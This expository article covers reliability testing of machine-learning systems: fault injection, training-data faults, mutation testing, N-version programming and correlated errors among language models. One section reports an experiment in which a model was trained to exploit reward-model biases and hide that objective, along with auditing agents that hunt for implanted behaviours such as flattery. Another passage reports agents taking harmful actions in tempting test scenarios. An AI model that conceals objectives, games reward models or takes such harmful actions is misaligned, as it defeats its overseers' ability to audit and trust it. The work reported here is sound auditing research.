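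The defects were permanent, but their effects were intermittent. On one faulty processor, the team trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run diverged. A learned bias is much easier to reproduce if someone knows which inputs to try.

Standard hardware tests miss many faulty processors. Lei and colleagues report a detection rate of about 70%, whereas Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), who also worked with ByteDance, write in *SDCs in the Wild* that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. The two groups may be describing different tests, but both say that faults are missed because many appear only with particular data. Zheng and colleagues therefore rerun the exact training work that triggered the problem and compare the result with one from healthy hardware.

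Real incidents also help researchers judge fault models. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* criticises software tools for injecting hypothetical patterns of damage, and instead simulates faults inside a processor's logic gates. Zheng and colleagues found that memory did not cause the incidents they studied, but Lei and colleagues found a stored number that had changed by a single bit without triggering ECC. Single-bit memory faults are therefore still worth testing.

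A hardware fault during training can leave lasting errors in a model's weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and cause lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating the latest training step could effectively limit the harm. If developers keep the damaged weights in the finished model, it will behave the same way even on fault-free hardware.

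### The trained model as its own reference

In its simplest form, a hardware campaign counts a run as correct if it matches the reference run. For the invented pedestrian detector, the reference run misses 60 of the 200 wheelchair users. An injected fault could have four results for any one of the 200:

| Reference run | Run with the fault | Campaign's verdict | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
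| Detected | Detected | No effect | Correct detection |
| Detected | Missed | Corruption | New error |
| Missed | Missed | No effect | The learned error again |
| Missed | Detected | Corruption | Correct detection |

The company could inject a million faults without discovering the bias. If a fault made the detector find a wheelchair user it normally misses, that correct detection would even count as damage in the campaign.

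Comparing accuracy instead of raw outputs avoids the mistake in the last row, because accuracy is measured against correct labels. But the campaign still measures only the change from the reference run. Phi answered 16% of the yes-or-no questions wrongly before anyone injected a fault. The labelled test reveals those errors, and the bit flips add no information about them.

The agent experiments show the same limit. In scenarios designed to tempt an agent into harmful acts, the model Qwen3.6-27B took a harmful action in 33.3% of clean runs and 42.2% of runs with faults. The faults explain at most the difference of about nine percentage points, because the harmful actions in clean runs are part of the model's ordinary behaviour. Two other models took harmful actions slightly less often with faults than without, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects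 of faults from normal variation.

A poor model can look robust. Huang and colleagues found that faults had little measurable effect on a multilingual task where the models did little better than guessing. Even a detector that never reports a person would probably pass almost every injection test.

Defences against hardware faults also miss errors that come from training. A checksum, for example, tests whether a neuron's outputs for several inputs add up to its output for the sum of those inputs. Suppose a neuron has weights 5 and 6 and receives the inputs (1, 2) and then (3, 4). Its outputs should be 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The combined input (4, 6) also gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a hardware fault turns 39 into 38, the sums differ and the program can repeat the calculation. But if training should have produced a weight of 3 instead of 6, the sums still match, because the checksum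 tests only the multiplication. Huang and colleagues protected less than a third of the matrix arithmetic with checksums and recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to hardware faults.

They also tried generating the first token of each answer twice and starting again if the two differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by about 3%. A learned error would usually produce the same wrong token both times.

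### Faults in the training data

Faults injected into the training data are closer to the usual source of bias. Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, built a tool that mislabels, duplicates or deletes random training examples. They trained image classifiers on the damaged data and compared them with classifiers of the same design trained on the original data. In one case, wrong labels on 30% of the examples led a network to mistake a 70 km/h speed limit sign for a sign warning of a right-hand bend.

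The researchers trained seven designs on each dataset. The best accuracy that any single design reached shows how much the damage mattered:

| Training data | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| 30% duplicated | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| 30% deleted | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| 30% mislabelled | 72.7% | 89.0% |

The traffic sign networks were surprisingly resilient to wrong labels, probably because the errors were random. With 43 kinds of sign, 30% random mislabelling leaves 70% of the images of a given sign correctly labelled and gives each wrong label to less than 1% of them. The correct label is still by far the most common, so a network can learn it. The annotators who marked only people "walking or standing" would mislabel every wheelchair user in the same way, even though wheelchair users are only a small part of the data. Resilience to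 random mislabelling is therefore weak evidence of resilience to consistent mislabelling.

Chan and colleagues measure the damage among the test images that the original network classified correctly:

$$\text{accuracy delta}=\frac{\text{images the original got right and the damaged network gets wrong}}{\text{images the original got right}}$$

This isolates the effect of the injected fault but excludes errors the original model already made. Suppose the company retrains its detector on damaged data, and the new version misses the same 60 wheelchair users plus 14 of the 140 the original found. The accuracy delta for wheelchair users is 14/140, or 10%, but the new detector misses 74 of the 200, or 37%.

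Faults spread evenly through the data can still affect some classes more than others. When Chan and colleagues deleted 30% of the photographs at random, a group of seven networks that vote on each image lost the most accuracy on cats. It lost little accuracy on dogs, although it had often misclassified them before the deletion. The group's initial accuracy on a class therefore did not predict how much accuracy it would lose.

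It is less clear whether hardware faults harm some groups of people more than others. Huang and colleagues report their results by task, and Rubey and colleagues by model and scenario, rather than by demographic group. The closest evidence comes from *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023), which did not inject faults but found that training the same model on different hardware can change accuracy by different amounts for different demographic groups. A bit flip might still cause more errors for a group whose members the network recognises only by a narrow margin, because a smaller disturbance would change the output. Engineers could check this with little extra work by splitting the results of an existing fault-injection campaign by group.

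### Mutation testing

Engineers can also use injected faults to check their tests. In mutation testing of ordinary software, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the existing tests on the altered version, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If all pass, the tests would probably miss a real mistake of that kind.

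Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to neural networks in *DeepMutation*. Their tool creates mutants by damaging the training data or the training program, or by altering the finished network, for example by shuffling a neuron's weights. A test image kills class c of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns the image to c and the mutant does not. The mutation score is the share of all combinations of mutant and class that the test set kills:

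$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\sum_{m}\text{number of classes killed in mutant } m}{\text{number of mutants}\times\text{number of classes}}$$

The original network is again the reference, so none of the 60 missed wheelchair users could kill a mutant.

Because training is partly random, a single changed answer does not show that a mutation had any effect. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) therefore trains both the original program and the mutant several times and tests for a difference in accuracy that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Its mutations are based on real faults made by developers, such as wrong labels, missing training data and badly chosen training settings.

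A mutation aimed at a particular group could help the company find gaps in its test set. Suppose the company deletes every wheelchair user from the training images, retrains the detector several times, and finds that the new versions miss all 200 wheelchair users in the test set. The overall miss rate rises from 1.58% to 2.98%, which the company would probably notice. If the test set contained no wheelchair users, the miss rate would hardly change and the mutant would survive, which would reveal the gap.

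But someone has to think of wheelchair users before making that mutation. Random deletion removes the same share of every group, so it is much less likely to expose the gap. A high mutation score also reflects only the test set, so the tests can kill every mutant even when the detector is seriously biased.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Error seeding uses planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones a search has missed. Suppose a team plants 20 flaws in a system and asks independent testers to look for problems. They find 15 of the planted flaws and 6 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found three-quarters of each:

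$$\text{natural flaws}\approx\frac{\text{natural found}\times\text{planted}}{\text{planted found}}=\frac{6\times 20}{15}=8$$

About two natural flaws therefore remain. With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. The testers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would put the total number of natural flaws between about 7 and 12. Allowing for luck in finding the six would widen that range.

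The assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find is a more serious weakness. If testers find 75% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones, the six natural flaws they found suggest a total of 30. The formula would still give 8, and planting more flaws of the same kind would only make that wrong estimate look more precise.

Planted flaws have an advantage over hardware faults in neural networks because researchers can put them into the weights through training, which is also how a real bias gets there. Domino, a slice discovery method, was tested on flaws planted this way and recovered 36% of them. That rate applies to natural weaknesses only as far as they resemble the planted ones.

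### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic planted a flaw in a language model and asked people to find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them, and finally trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

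The resulting model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the second step, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, beyond separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and failed to find the objective.

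This is encouraging evidence that auditors can find a learned flaw without a specification that describes it. But the test involved only one model and four teams, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate. The planted flaw was also unusual in ways that could have made it easier or harder to find. The training data contained documents that described the biases in plain words, which would have helped anyone who searched it, and natural biases rarely come with such descriptions. But the researchers had also trained the model to conceal its objective, and most biased classifiers have no such training.

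Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which makes it practical to repeat an audit many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations. A different agent, which tries a wide range of prompts, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models.

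Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They implanted the behaviours in several ways, and an auditing agent found those learned from made-up documents more easily than those learned from example conversations. The detection rate for planted flaws therefore depends strongly on how researchers plant them, and nobody knows which method best imitates a bias that arises by accident.

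## Why do independently built programs fail together?

A system with three computers can survive many of the hardware faults that engineers inject. All three run the same program on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. The vote fails only if two or three computers fail together. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability

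$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

For p = 1%, the result is about 0.03%, so voting makes failure more than 30 times rarer. This calculation suits parts that wear out independently, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, but not a design fault that all three copies of a program share. Hardware can have shared design faults too. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected every part of a triply redundant system.

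### Separate teams and separate programs

N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, replaces the three copies with three different programs. Separate teams write them from the same specification without discussing their work. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs disagreed for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red when their outputs differed.

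In theory, the method gives very high reliability with a modest amount of testing. Suppose a safety system has three versions and works as long as one of them does. If each version fails on at most 1% of demands, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on at most one demand in a million. By the rule of three, about 300 tests per version without a failure would support the 1% figure, whereas supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing the whole system would take about three million.

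Building several versions of a program reduces the testing needed only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption for the most critical systems. Showing that versions almost never fail together would take about as many tests as testers had hoped to avoid.

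### Why some inputs defeat several teams

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that programs are unlikely to fail independently, even if the teams that build them work in complete isolation. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) sets out the argument.

A team could have written many different programs from the same specification, so its finished program is like a random draw from all of these. The difficulty function d(x) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input x. If two isolated teams have the same difficulty function, both programs fail on x with probability d(x) × d(x). Averaging over the operational profile, where X is the next input to arrive, gives the probability that both fail in use:

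$$E\big[d(X)^2\big]=\big(E[d(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(d(X)\big)$$

The equation is the definition of variance, rearranged. The first term on the right is the square of a single program's average failure probability, which is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

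Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If the chance of failure is 1% on every input, two independently built programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If the chance is 50% on 2% of inputs and zero on the rest, they fail together on 0.5% of inputs, or 50 times as many. If every program fails on the same 1% of inputs, they fail together on 1%, so adding a second program does not help.

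The programs do not influence each other in any of these cases. When one fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to have failed too. This result holds for the average pair, and a particular pair might still never fail on the same input.

### Three pedestrian detectors

Suppose the company builds three pedestrian detectors separately. Each misses 1% of people on foot and 30% of wheelchair users, and within each group their misses are independent. The car accepts the majority's answer.

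An engineer who knows only the overall miss rate of 1.58% would put it into the voting formula and predict a majority miss rate of 0.074%, or about seven pedestrians in 10,000. The correct calculation applies the formula to each group separately:

$$0.98\times 0.0298\% \;+\; 0.02\times 21.6\% \;\approx\; 0.46\%$$

| | Missed by one detector | Missed by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 people on foot | 98 (1%) | 3 (0.03%) |
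| 200 wheelchair users | 60 (30%) | 43 (21.6%) |
| All 10,000 | 158 (1.58%) | 46 (0.46%) |

The true miss rate is about six times the predicted rate. Voting removes nearly all the misses of people on foot but only slightly more than a quarter of the misses of wheelchair users, so wheelchair users' share of all misses rises from 38% to 94%. A single detector is 30 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as a person on foot, and the majority vote is about 725 times as likely. With voting, the overall miss rate is far below the acceptance limit of 2%, so the company has even less reason to look for the problem.

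A miss rate of 21.6% is close to the best the company could expect from three such detectors, because the calculation treats all wheelchair users as equally difficult to detect. If each detector missed every wheelchair user seen from the side and found all the others, the three would always agree and the majority vote would still miss 30%. If each detector missed more than half of a group, voting would raise the miss rate, for example from 60% to 64.8% by the same calculation that gave 21.6%.

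### Making the versions differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams find the same inputs difficult. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption. If d_A and d_B are the difficulty functions of two different development processes, both programs fail with probability

$$E[d_A(X)]\,E[d_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(d_A(X),d_B(X)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A project manager can try to make it negative by requiring the teams to use different methods, which researchers call forced diversity. If the covariance is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

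Suppose the company trains a second kind of detector on photographs from hospitals and care homes. It misses 2% of people on foot but only 0.5% of wheelchair users. The company pairs it with one of the original detectors, and the car brakes if either reports a pedestrian. Both miss the same pedestrian with probability

$$0.98\times 1\%\times 2\% \;+\; 0.02\times 30\%\times 0.5\% \;\approx\; 0.023\%$$

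If these two detectors failed independently, they would both miss 0.031% of pedestrians, the product of their overall miss rates of 1.58% and 1.97%. The share they both miss is lower than that. Two detectors of the original kind would both miss 0.19% of pedestrians, about eight times as many as this pair, even though each has a lower overall miss rate than the hospital detector.

However, the company could design this pair only because it knew that the first detector was bad at finding wheelchair users. Using a different programming language or network design might not change which inputs are difficult. Salako and Strigini warn that using two different development processes is not in itself a reason to expect especially few joint failures.

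Negative correlation does occur in practice. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes faults in two versions of a nuclear reactor protection program. One faulty function erred only by giving 1 and its counterpart only by giving 0, so they could never both be wrong about the same input.

Salako and Strigini also study teams that are not isolated. Suppose all three pedestrian detectors learn from the same labels, and there is a 50% chance that the annotators' instructions mention wheelchairs. Each detector misses 5% of wheelchair users if the instructions mention wheelchairs and 55% if they don't. The average for each detector is still 30%, but majority voting now misses 29%, so it barely helps.

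Completely isolating the teams also has drawbacks. According to Salako and Strigini, Boeing decided against diverse application software for the 777 because separating the teams would have impeded communication. They treat isolation as a trade-off. Sending every team the same correction to the specification removes one shared cause of faults, but it may also spread a single view of how to solve the problem.

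The same formula applies when one program checks another's work instead of voting with it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses it for AI models that write and test software, and cites evidence that language models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models improve.

### The launch interceptor experiment

Several early experiments found shared faults, but Knight and Leveson were the first to design one specifically to test whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each student worked alone, in Pascal, from the same specification. A program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

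Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false results, and they recorded a failure if any of these differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They estimated that a million such inputs might correspond to about 20 years of operation.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed (the original table lists 21 that did, though some later accounts say 24), and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independence would have produced only about 127 joint failures. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

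Some of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed on every input where the second did. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails after rounding.

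The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common education does not fully explain the results. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

### The dispute over the result

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

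Avižienis called Knight and Leveson's experiment a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers". They replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, much lower than the rates his group had published for its own experiments, which had also used students. Another critic thought 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the acceptance tests were only meant to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment.

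The critics also cited their later experiment with six programming languages, in which they had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The experiment also had not tested for statistical independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought left the teams little room to differ.

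A later NASA-led study of 20 programs also found that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Its research team included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. On this narrow question, the evidence clearly favours Knight and Leveson.

They had never claimed that voting was useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, so voting cut failures from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the original table implies that the rate would have been about one per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

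The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply that voting made failures 30 times rarer in the NASA study, but Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only four times rarer.

Bishop partly supports the critics' emphasis on careful development. In a later flight-control experiment, 11 of 12 programs had no known faults after a second round of acceptance tests, so any group of three would include at most one program with a known fault, and the other two could outvote it. He concludes that diversity inspires most confidence when each program is already unlikely to contain a fault.

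He also identifies a cause of joint failure that doesn't depend on programmers making similar mistakes. Suppose a program gives a warning if any of several conditions is true. An error that turns one condition from false to true changes the output only when all the others are false. Let P₀ be the probability that the correct output is "no warning", and suppose that two programs have unrelated internal errors of this kind, with probabilities a and b. They fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and both fail with probability abP₀. Compared with independence, joint failures are more frequent by a factor of

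$$\frac{abP_0}{(aP_0)(bP_0)}=\frac{1}{P_0}$$

If P₀ is 5%, the programs fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts. The launch interceptor specification contains many such "or" conditions, so Bishop suspects it may be close to a worst case. This effect is an example of a varying difficulty function, because inputs that expose the programs' hidden errors are hard for both of them.

Programs can also fail together because they share a faulty specification. In one early reactor experiment, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier project had helped to correct, and they attributed none of their common faults to it. Even so, voting among separately built programs cannot correct a wrong requirement that they all follow. Bishop warns that heavy investment in diverse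 programs may produce only "high conformity to the wrong specification".

### Programs written by AI agents

For a long time, only a few critical systems used N-version programming because paying several teams was expensive. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so researchers are again studying whether versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the launch interceptor experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems with 23 language models and asked each combination for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these programs on a million random inputs.

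| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |

More of the new programs had no failures, but joint failures were still nearly four times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages did not remove the problem, since many programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues found 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected under independence. The Shape of Code gives slightly different counts, 424 and six, which lead to the same conclusion.

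Geometry was again the main difficulty. Two of the 15 launch conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents wrote programs that calculated the circle passing through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit were 6, a program with this error would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

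Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for two other conditions, where the text allows more than one way to measure an angle. The circle error looks more like an ordinary geometry mistake, since the requirement that the points fit inside a circle is clear enough.

The researchers also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues consider these results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

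Much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 56% of all failures by single programs. The other 47 average 173 failures each. Two sound programs can outvote the bad one on the many inputs where it fails alone.

The published totals are close to what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the possible groups of three would contain at least two of those 18 programs. In fact, 5,452 groups had failures, with an average of about 416 each. If so, a single program had a 37.5% chance of being wrong on those inputs, and a group of three had a 31% chance. Roughly four-fifths of the fall in average failures from 387 to 131 came from outvoting the worst program on inputs where only it failed. As with the pedestrian detectors, voting removed most of the isolated errors but few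 of the shared ones.

Longer acceptance tests might have provided much of the same benefit. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. A 95% chance of catching the shared error, which affects about 0.04% of inputs, would require about 7,000 tests. These tests also need a test oracle, which new software often lacks.

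Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 12 language models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They compared only programs that passed three basic tests, and counted a program or vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test for that problem.

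They also measured what fraction of the possible gain in reliability voting achieved. For example, if single programs had an average reliability of 0.80 and a vote among programs that failed independently would reach 0.90, a real vote that reached 0.84 would have achieved 0.4 of the possible gain.

In the experiment, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with voting among three and 0.91 with voting among five. Voting produced 43% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently with three programs, and 44% with five. When all the programs came from the same model, these shares fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing models therefore helped, while changing the programming language helped less and changing the prompt made little difference.

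The baseline assumes that all tests are equally difficult. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from tests that are hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts, rather than from a tendency the models share. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing failures on ordinary and extreme inputs separately, but tests within each category can still differ in difficulty.

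They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Counting failure patterns can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is.

In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the best single model, GPT-OSS, produced programs with a reliability of 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 reached by the best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini. They therefore advise developers to test the best single model before generating several versions. None of the models studied was among the largest available, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

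## Can voting or monitoring at run time catch a trained model's errors?

A company can train several networks for the same task and run them side by side, much as engineers run separately written programs. A majority vote can mask an error by rejecting the wrong answer, so the system carries on. The company can also detect a possible error by comparing the answers, as DeepXplore does before release. At run time, a disagreement can make a car slow down or pass a decision to a person.

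Comparing detectors' outputs can reveal errors that a majority vote doesn't correct. In the earlier example, three pedestrian detectors each missed 30% of 200 wheelchair users, independently of each other. A majority vote would correct the error for the roughly 88 people missed by only one detector, but it would still miss about 43 people. For about 38 of those 43, one detector would disagree with the other two, so a car that slowed down at every disagreement would overlook only about 5 people. But if all three detectors miss the same 60 people, they never disagree about them, and neither voting nor comparing outputs helps.

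### N-version machine learning

*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) adapts N-version programming to trained models. Small changes in the input can change a model's output, so a system can gain diversity from different models, different inputs (such as two cameras at different angles), or both.

In Machida's numerical example, each model errs on 20% of inputs, so if errors were independent, two answers would both be wrong 4% of the time. If one model processes pictures from two cameras, and an error on one picture means a 40% chance of an error on the other, both answers are wrong 8% of the time. If two models process the same picture and share half of their errors, both answers are wrong 10% of the time. These calculations count the system as successful if either answer is right, although two conflicting answers don't show which one to use.

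Two measures describe the range within which any voting rule must work. Let S be the set of test inputs and E_i the inputs on which model i errs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=1-\frac{|E_1\cap E_2\cap\dots\cap E_n|}{|S|}\qquad \mathrm{Cer}=1-\frac{|E_1\cup E_2\cup\dots\cup E_n|}{|S|}$$

Cov, the coverage of errors, is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right. Cer, the certainty of accurate prediction, is the share on which all of them are right. A voting rule can only choose among the models' answers, so its accuracy can't exceed Cov. If it always accepts a unanimous answer, its accuracy can't fall below Cer.

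Machida measured both in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, using 10,000 handwritten digits and three kinds of model. A neural network misread 109 digits, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) misread 293, and a support vector machine, another older kind of classifier, misread 296. Cov was 99.34% and Cer 95.61%. Together with the error counts, these figures show how often the models failed together:

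| Models that erred | Digits | Majority vote | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,561 | Right | No |
| One | 246 | Right | Yes |
| Two | 127 | Fails | Yes |
| All three | 66 | Fails | Only if their wrong answers differ |

The vote fails on 193 digits, compared with 109 for the neural network alone and about 15 if the models' errors were independent. Based on the published overlaps between the models' errors, voting would correct 20 of the network's errors but add 104 new ones, on digits where the network was right and both weaker models were wrong. Comparing the models' answers would flag at least 127 of the 193 failures, but it would also flag 246 correct results. Machida concludes that diverse models are mainly useful for detecting errors.

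Voting worked better with three neural networks of different designs, but by the same calculation, their vote would fail on 90 digits, one more than the best of the three alone.

Changing the input slightly was less reliable. In Machida's test on Belgian traffic signs, one network misread 3 of 45 stop signs, while a network of a different design read all 45 correctly. Machida also gave the first network shifted, rotated and noisy copies of each sign, and it misread the same three signs in every copy. It read the original and all three copies correctly for only 29% of the stop signs, so the copies mostly added disagreements about signs it had originally read correctly.

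### Several detectors in a simulated car

A street picture usually contains several objects, but the original definitions of Cov and Cer count the whole picture as an error if a model misses one bicycle. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, therefore compute both measures from individual objects, including false detections. They took 2,000 pictures with each of five cameras in a driving simulator. One experiment used up to five different models to analyse the centre camera's pictures, and the other used one model to analyse pictures from up to five cameras.

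| Versions | Cov, different models | Cer, different models | Cov, different cameras | Cer, different cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 62.8% | 90.3% | 68.7% |

Different models shared fewer errors than different cameras did. The cameras were at most 60 centimetres from the centre, so their pictures were similar. Even with five models, all were wrong in 4.4% of cases, and no voting rule can correct those.

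Real voting rules achieved only part of the possible gain. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output with mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The best single model scored 0.588. Keeping only the objects that at least half of the models detected raised the score to 0.609 with four models but lowered it to 0.559 with five.

Models from the YOLO family of detectors shared many errors. Pairs of YOLO models had a Cov of about 84% to 85%, while a YOLO model paired with the detector FCOS reached 92%. Nagao and Machida attribute this to the YOLO models' similar designs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest Cov among all 21 pairs came from a YOLO model and SSD, which has a different design.

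A driving experiment shows what happens after a vote. In 2024, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, installed three sizes of YOLO model in a simulated car and damaged some of them by altering random weights. At least two models had to agree on an object before the car acted on it. Each configuration drove the same route ten times:

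| Models in the car | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One sound | 0 |
| One damaged | 9 |
| Two sound | 0 |
| One sound, one damaged | 6 or 7 |
| Three sound | 0 |
| Two sound, one damaged | 0 |
| One sound, two damaged | 5 or 7 |
| Three damaged | 8 |

Two sound models could outvote a damaged one. But with one sound model and one damaged model, the car did worse than with a single sound model. When the two disagreed, the voter gave no output, so the car kept its speed and often hit the vehicle in front. Detecting a disagreement helps only if the system then responds safely.

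The experiment is evidence about hardware faults and attacks more than about learned errors. Each faulty model had its own random damage, and the undamaged models never caused a collision on this short route. Wen and colleagues therefore had no case where three undamaged models missed the same vehicle because of their training.

### Language models that fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a committee of language models from different companies would be diverse. They used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

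On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

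Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. Mistakes in the answer key could also increase the measured agreement, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. This would happen more often with accurate models.

Comparing all answers instead of only the wrong ones also makes accurate models look similar, even if their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors will both be right on 81% of questions. To correct for this, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA. It adjusts for each model's accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that models assign to the options.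 They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

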